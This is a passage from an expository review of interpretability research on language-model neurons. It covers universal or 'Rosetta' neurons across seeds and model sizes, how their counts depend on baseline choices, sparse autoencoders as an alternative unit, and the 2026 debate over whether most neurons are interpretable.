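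They tested this with several indirect measures. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average vocabulary kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rises with model size, which means their direct effects become more concentrated on a few tokens. The average for other neurons stays much lower. Pre-activation kurtosis follows the same pattern in Pythia and in the image model OpenCLIP. GPT-5.4 also judged a growing share of OpenCLIP's Rosetta neurons to be monosemantic in larger models, and a shrinking share of its other neurons. They found the same trends in DINOv2 and in image-generating diffusion models.

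They tested GPT-5.4's judgments by giving it the 20 images that most activated a neuron and having it pick out five more activating images from a set of ten. It classified 79 percent of the images correctly, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so its judgments captured something about what the neurons respond to. It still missed about 30 percent of the activating images.

Two earlier studies found signs that neurons are more selective in larger models, but did not test whether the same neurons recur across seeds. Voita and colleagues found more token detectors in larger OPT models, but also more dead neurons, which are never active. In 2023, Gurnee and others found that larger models represent features more sparsely on average, though not for every feature. These results are compatible with the study by Bills and others, because the typical neuron can become harder to explain while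 a growing minority becomes easier to explain.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* also reports that the Rosetta neurons of larger models respond to more specialised text. The researchers found the 20 passages that most activated each neuron, then divided each text type's share of those passages by its share of the whole sample. Code makes up 12 percent of the sample, so if 24 percent of the top passages were code, its ratio would be 2. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, the ratios for code and mathematics rise with model size, while in Pythia those for general prose and conversation fall. Random samples of other neurons show no such steady shift. The theory predicts the shift in Rosetta neurons if specialised features rank lower in importance, since larger networks isolate more of the lower-ranked features.

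### Using one neuron to filter data

The researchers also tested whether a single Rosetta neuron could select useful training data. They used the two JavaScript neurons in Pythia-6.9B, one with a counterpart in another model and one without. They trained GPT-2 1.5B, which had seen little code, on about 16 million tokens chosen in different ways, then measured its perplexity on new JavaScript. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

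| Additional training data | F1 of the selection | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.73 |
| Random code in six languages | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by a neuron without a counterpart | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript in the collection | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The data selected by the Rosetta neuron was as good as the true JavaScript data, within the uncertainty of about 0.05. The neuron without a counterpart closed about 60 percent of the gap between random code and true JavaScript, probably because it selected PHP and other web code that resembles JavaScript. The practical difference between the two neurons is therefore smaller than you would expect from their F1 scores.

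Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the programming language of each function also gave an F1 score of 0.98, while DSIR, a statistical filter that needs examples of JavaScript, reached 0.83. Using the neuron was twice as fast as asking the model, at 179 functions per second compared with 89, because the neuron is in the middle of the network and the later layers don't have to run. The experiment shows how selective one Rosetta neuron in a fairly large model can be, but not whether selectivity grows with size, because the researchers didn't repeat it with a smaller model.

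### Why the 2024 count fell instead of rising

In both the 2024 and 2026 studies, the share of matching neurons falls as models grow. The studies measure different things, and their results for the number of matching neurons differ. The number fell between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium in the 2024 study, but it rose with size in every language comparison in the 2026 study, including the one between Pythia and GPT-2.

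| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Five seeds of the same model | Mostly different families of similar size |
| Rule | Average best match at least 0.5 above the rotated baseline | Each neuron is the other's best match |
| Minimum strength | About 0.70 if the baseline is 0.20 | None |
| Near-duplicates with the same best match | All can count | Only one can count |
| Text | 100 million tokens | About 10 million tokens |

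The number of universal neurons depends heavily on the rule used to identify them. In Pythia-160M, about 465 neurons are universal by the 2024 definition, but 3,156 have a mutual match in another seed. Many of the mutual matches must therefore be too weak to meet the 2024 definition.

The power law can explain only part of the fall in GPT-2's share of universal neurons. With exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, going from 36,864 to 98,304 neurons would multiply the number of matches by 1.6 to 2.0. GPT-2 medium would then have about 2,500 to 3,000 universal neurons, or 2.5 to 3.1 percent, instead of 1,253. If the theory is right, the stricter threshold doesn't resolve the conflict either, because the number of features above any fixed correlation should grow with model size.

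Near-duplicates are more common in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium, which could explain some of the rest. Neurons that share a best match can all count as universal, but at most one of them can be part of a mutual pair. Applying mutual matching to the Stanford models would show whether GPT-2 small still has more shared neurons once each partner counts only once.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) raises another possibility, that subtracting the rotated baseline could make larger models seem to have fewer universal neurons. This could happen if the baseline grows faster with model size than the correlation with real neurons does. The example below uses invented neurons to show how.

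| Model | Best match | Rotated baseline | Excess | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Larger | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.48 | No |

The neuron in the larger model has a better match but fails the test. Shi and colleagues propose using the same baseline for models of all sizes. With a baseline of 0.20, both neurons would pass.

Shi and colleagues mainly study measures that compare whole representations, and they describe a similar reversal in those measures. When researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score, the score expected by chance can depend on the model. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting for chance changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues don't test whether anything similar happened in GPT-2.

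Having more neurons wouldn't necessarily raise the baseline. In an idealised layer, the neurons are independent and one is an exact counterpart of the neuron being matched. The best random mixture then has a correlation of about 0.065 if the layer is as wide as GPT-2 small's, and 0.057 if it is as wide as GPT-2 medium's. The wider layer has more mixtures, but each neuron contributes less to each one. For the baseline to rise, the larger model would probably need stronger patterns shared across its layers.

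Gurnee and colleagues' results also suggest that the baseline doesn't depend only on the number of neurons. They describe the distributions of the best match, the baseline and the excess correlation as almost identical in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, with GPT-2 small as the outlier. If only the number of neurons mattered, Pythia-160M's baseline should resemble GPT-2 small's. The objection could still explain the difference between the two GPT-2 models if something else in Pythia's training also raised its baseline.

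The proposed fixed baseline is easy to apply. Subtracting the same number from every neuron's best-match correlation is equivalent to setting a single threshold for that correlation, and the journal version by Gurnee and colleagues already plots how many neurons exceed each value. But a fixed baseline would no longer remove patterns that are stronger in some models than in others. If GPT-2 medium has stronger patterns across its layers, some of its high correlations would reflect those patterns rather than specific counterparts. Reporting the share of universal neurons with both baselines would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

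### What the PolyPythias runs could settle

The PolyPythias models would allow a much better test of the 2024 result. Together with the original Pythia runs, they provide ten seeds at each of five sizes. The largest size has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest, while the source of the training text and the other settings stay the same. The 2026 study compared two seeds by mutual matching, which uses only a small part of this collection and doesn't show how excess correlation changes with size.

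Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M have the same numbers of neurons as GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, respectively. If size alone caused the fall in GPT-2, the universal share should fall by a similar factor in Pythia, from 1.26 percent in the 160M model to about 0.4 percent in the 410M model. If the share follows the 2026 power law, it should fall to between 0.8 and 0.9 percent. A much smaller fall than in GPT-2 would suggest that GPT-2 small is unusual.

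Ten seeds would also allow error bars, which the 2024 figures lack. Researchers could use each run in turn as model a to get ten universal shares at each size and see how much the result depends on the reference model. They could use the same activations to compute the shares with a separate baseline for each size, with a fixed baseline, and by mutual matching. Matching two models of around 100 million parameters on 10 million tokens took about 4 GPU-hours in the 2026 study, so comparing all 45 pairs of Pythia-160M runs by the same method would take roughly 180 GPU-hours.

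Van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers among the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, in which the loss suddenly spiked and performance dropped. Including them could make universal neurons look less common in the largest model. At the four smaller sizes, accuracy on some tasks fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so the final checkpoints may not be the fairest ones to compare. Each seed determines not only the starting weights but also how the training program shuffles documents and packs them into sequences, so no two runs train on exactly the same sequences.

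The largest PolyPythias models have about a twentieth as many neurons as the largest models in the 2026 study, so they can't show whether the 2024 measure follows the same trend at larger sizes. Ten Llama-2-7B models that Madaan and others trained from different seeds in 2024 would extend the range considerably. Van der Wal and colleagues mention these models, but the checkpoints weren't public when their paper was written.

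## Whether the low count makes neurons the wrong unit of study

Gurnee and colleagues drew different conclusions from the same count in the preprint and journal versions of their 2024 paper. In the January preprint, they took the low share of universal neurons as a further sign that single neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis" for most of what a network does. In the June journal version, they wrote only that about 1 to 5 percent of neurons "pass a certain threshold of universality across models". They gave no reason for the change.

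The researchers didn't defend neurons as the unit of study in the journal version either. In both versions, they warned that focusing on single neurons may leave out most of what the network computes, and suggested repeating the experiment on a learned dictionary of directions, which they thought more likely to contain the model's true features.

### The missing premise

The preprint's conclusion follows from the low count only if we add the unstated premise that a good unit of analysis has to recur in models trained from other seeds.

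Whether the low count makes neurons the wrong unit depends on what a researcher wants to do with them. A catalogue of parts that applies to every new model requires parts that recur, but an explanation of why one model gave a particular answer does not. Similarly, two compilers can turn the same program into different machine code, and an engineer can still follow either version one instruction at a time.

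Other definitions of a good unit don't mention seeds. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit is monosemantic:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description covers its behaviour;
- it plays a single causal role in the model;
- it can't be split into smaller components.

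A neuron could meet all five and still exist in only one training run. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a basic unit to explain the model's internal activity accurately and to stay clear when the text changes. It reports that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements. Its stability requirement applies to different texts, not different seeds.

Even if we accept the premise, a low count of universal neurons is weak evidence that neurons are hard to understand. In the earlier simple model of coincidence, perfectly monosemantic neurons would rarely match across seeds if there were enough possible features.

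Two runs can also divide the same subject differently. Suppose a text collection mentions old sports cars, new sports cars, old family cars and new family cars equally often. One model has a neuron for sports cars, and the other has a neuron for old cars. Both neurons are easy to describe, but each is active on only half of the other's tokens, so their correlation is about 0.5 and neither is universal.

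The preprint also draws a conclusion about behaviours from evidence about neurons. A small share of neurons can be involved in much of what a model does. The ablations by Nandan and colleagues suggest that universal neurons matter more than others, although the size of their control group is unclear. The 2024 count weights every neuron equally, regardless of how much the model's predictions depend on it.

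### Do sparse autoencoders do better?

The main alternative to neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. If x is a vector of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction its latent represents. Training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while holding most latents at zero, either by penalizing their size or by keeping only the k largest (a design called TopK). The autoencoder usually has many more latents than x has entries, so it can give separate latents to features that share neurons.

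Training an autoencoder also involves a random seed, so latents can be compared between two autoencoders trained on the same model or between autoencoders trained on two different models. Only the comparison between different models resembles the one in GPT-2.

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text, changing only the autoencoder's seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 latents for one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the latents had a counterpart under another seed. Paulo and Belrose could match latents by their weights because both autoencoders read the same activations, so their weights share one set of coordinates. The disagreement appeared in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders trained with a size penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones.

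The 30 percent can't be compared with the 1.27 percent for neurons, because it comes from matching weights within one model and has no rotated baseline. Neurons would pass this test automatically, because they are part of the model and finding them doesn't require a second training run.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of latents is a useful way to break up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features it uses. The unmatched latents may still be meaningful. If each autoencoder drew its 131,000 latents at random from a larger pool of equally useful features, a 30 percent overlap would imply a pool of about 437,000. Every latent would stand for a real feature, yet most would lack a counterpart in the other autoencoder. Real autoencoders don't draw at random, and some may split or merge the same features in different ways.

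*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* gives a more hopeful account. If a fixed set of basic features exists, larger autoencoders should recover more stable features. The paper finds this pattern in autoencoders trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors instead of predicting tokens. It also finds that autoencoders trained on different data recover some of the same features. Like the universality filter, this approach treats stability as a sign that a feature is real. But the number of stable features can grow while their share of all latents falls. For example, an autoencoder with 10,000 latents might have 5,000 stable ones (50%), and one with 40,000 might have 8,000 (20%).

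In 2023, Bricken and others at Anthropic trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their seed, and an autoencoder on each. The latents of the two models were mostly similar, and more similar to each other than to the neurons of their own model. This is the closest parallel to the GPT-2 comparison, and it supports studying latents rather than neurons, though one-layer models are far simpler than GPT-2. In 2024, Lan and others compared language models that differed in more than the seed. They paired latents by the correlation of their activations, then measured how similar the geometry of the paired sets was. They found substantial similarity between the sets, but this measure doesn't give the share of latents that have a close counterpart.

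A direct test would be to train an autoencoder on each of the Stanford GPT-2 models and compute the excess correlation of every latent. Latents could fail to match because the models differ or because the autoencoders do, so the test would also need a second autoencoder on model a as a control. If 30 percent of latents matched between the two autoencoders on model a, and 28 percent matched between models a and b, nearly all of the disagreement would come from the autoencoders.

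The unstated premise therefore counts against latents as well as neurons. Applied strictly, it would rule out about 70 percent of the latents in the Llama autoencoder, even without comparing two models. Latents may well recur across models more often than neurons do, but this evidence doesn't show that recurrence separates good units from bad ones.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents. Building on this result, they developed a method that uses gradients to trace which neurons contribute to a given behaviour. The method does not require training an autoencoder or choosing a seed for one.

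### The 2026 case for neurons

Several researchers went further in late 2026 and argued that most neurons in current language models are interpretable. The neurons in these models are gated. In the usual design, a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a function shaped much like the GeLU. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In GPT-2, by contrast, an activation never falls below about −0.17.

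*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an informal essay and working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

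Estimates from 2023 were far lower. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata and led by Bills found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and others rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

The essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new features during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these features were unrelated.

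Cammarata also withdraws some of the original evidence for superposition. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. Cammarata now calls this a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination to detect a car. After ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Architecture alone can therefore greatly change how many neurons are easy to interpret, so results from Qwen may not apply to GPT-2.

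The 90 percent figure is rough, as Cammarata says. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one feature. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could call separate features. Counting poles separately may also make the figure higher than a count of whole neurons would be. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81 percent of neurons would have one main feature at each pole, and many of these would still have two features in total.

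**Sparse activity and short descriptions.** The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from three kinds of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

1. They set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9 percent.
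2. They traced which components drive a neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest.
3. They had AI agents describe neurons in plain language, and tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. A judge model that saw only the description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as against random text.

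The descriptions also had to predict activations token by token. Replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that was recoverable, the predictions would have recovered about 0.058. This result covers only strong activations. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

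The 95 percent figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. The description "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random passages almost perfectly, even if the neuron didn't activate for any other ship. Predicting single tokens and writing new text that activates the neuron are harder to do with a vague description, so they are better evidence. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions.

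In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

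They also tested the objection that facts are spread over too many neurons to interpret. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For both uses, a neuron must be reliable within one model but does not need to recur in another.

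The John neuron also suggests that excess correlation would miss some counterparts. If a neuron in one model raised the score of "John" mostly in texts about software, and a neuron in another did so mostly in texts about religion, their activations would hardly correlate. One could look for such pairs in the Stanford models by comparing each neuron's direct effects on the 50,257 token scores, because all five models share a vocabulary. The method would work best in late layers, where neurons act most directly on the prediction.

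### How many interpretable neurons the filter would miss

If most neurons are interpretable, a filter that selects only 1 to 5 percent of all neurons must miss nearly all of the interpretable ones. The table shows the filter's best possible result for GPT-2 medium, assuming that all 1,253 universal neurons are interpretable.

| Interpretable share of all neurons | Interpretable neurons | Missed by the filter | Largest share it could find |
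|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1,671 | 418 | 75% |
| 10% | 9,830 | 8,577 | 13% |
| 50% | 49,152 | 47,899 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 88,474 | 87,221 | 1.4% |

The 1.7 percent comes from the 2023 OpenAI project, which studied GPT-2 XL, and the 90 percent comes from Cammarata's audits of a much newer model. The two middle rows are only for illustration. Nobody has measured the share in GPT-2 medium with the 2026 methods, so the filter could be finding most of the interpretable neurons there or almost none.

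The filter would also add little if most neurons were interpretable. At 90 percent, a random sample would be almost as good as the output of a perfect filter, so training four extra models would hardly be worthwhile. The filter would still help someone looking for features that recur across models.

### Replies to the case for neurons

Critics have questioned how far the sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues generalise, since they come from one model. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, six of them mixture-of-experts models. The test sets all but a model's most active neurons on each token to zero, and finds how few can be kept without raising the loss by more than 2.9 percent. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

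| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed falls with model size in all four families, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. By this measure, larger models are sparser but use more neurons on each token.

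This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to understand a prediction by reading its neurons. At one second each, reading 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token. But the test doesn't examine what the neurons respond to, so it doesn't show that they lack clear meanings. Many of them may also matter little to any particular question about the output, which is why circuit-tracing methods look for the neurons behind one behaviour instead of preserving the whole prediction.

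inneratom-ai also recounted the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The original figure of 7.8 percent (320 of 4,096 neurons) covers only the experts that the router chooses, and leaves out a shared expert that is active on every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent. The model is still fairly sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

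The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly code to one expert, any neuron in that expert will activate most strongly on code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Routing also can't explain Cammarata's result for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

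In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results rest on, and argues that explanations should predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt. The proposed tests use patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary web text might fail on these inputs. The same limit applies to universal neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues matched them only on text from the Pile.

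Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the apparent disagreement in the field disappears once researchers distinguish the purpose of each criterion. For example, the John neuron would probably fail a test for coherent inputs but pass one for a single effect. Likewise, a model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons to process a token even if each has a short, accurate description.

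### Why the GPT-2 count is unaffected

None of the 2026 studies of interpretable neurons compares models trained from different seeds. They also study newer and mostly much larger models with gated neurons, so even if all their claims are correct, the number of GPT-2 neurons with a close counterpart stays the same. Their findings would conflict with that low count only if every interpretable neuron had to recur across seeds.

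To repeat the seed comparison on gated models, researchers would have to score each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. Suppose a neuron in one model has feature f at its positive pole and g at its negative pole, and a neuron in another model has f and h. If the features are independent and equally strong, the two neurons correlate at only 0.5, so the 2024 score would reject the pair even though their positive poles match perfectly.

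Researchers could use the methods of Tigges and colleagues to get the missing figures for GPT-2. Agents could describe a random sample of universal neurons and a random sample of other neurons from the same layers, without knowing which were which, and researchers could test how well each description predicts activations on new text. If both groups had good descriptions, we could infer little from the low count about whether neurons are interpretable. If only the universal neurons had good descriptions, the doubts raised in the preprint about the rest would have much stronger support than the count alone provides.
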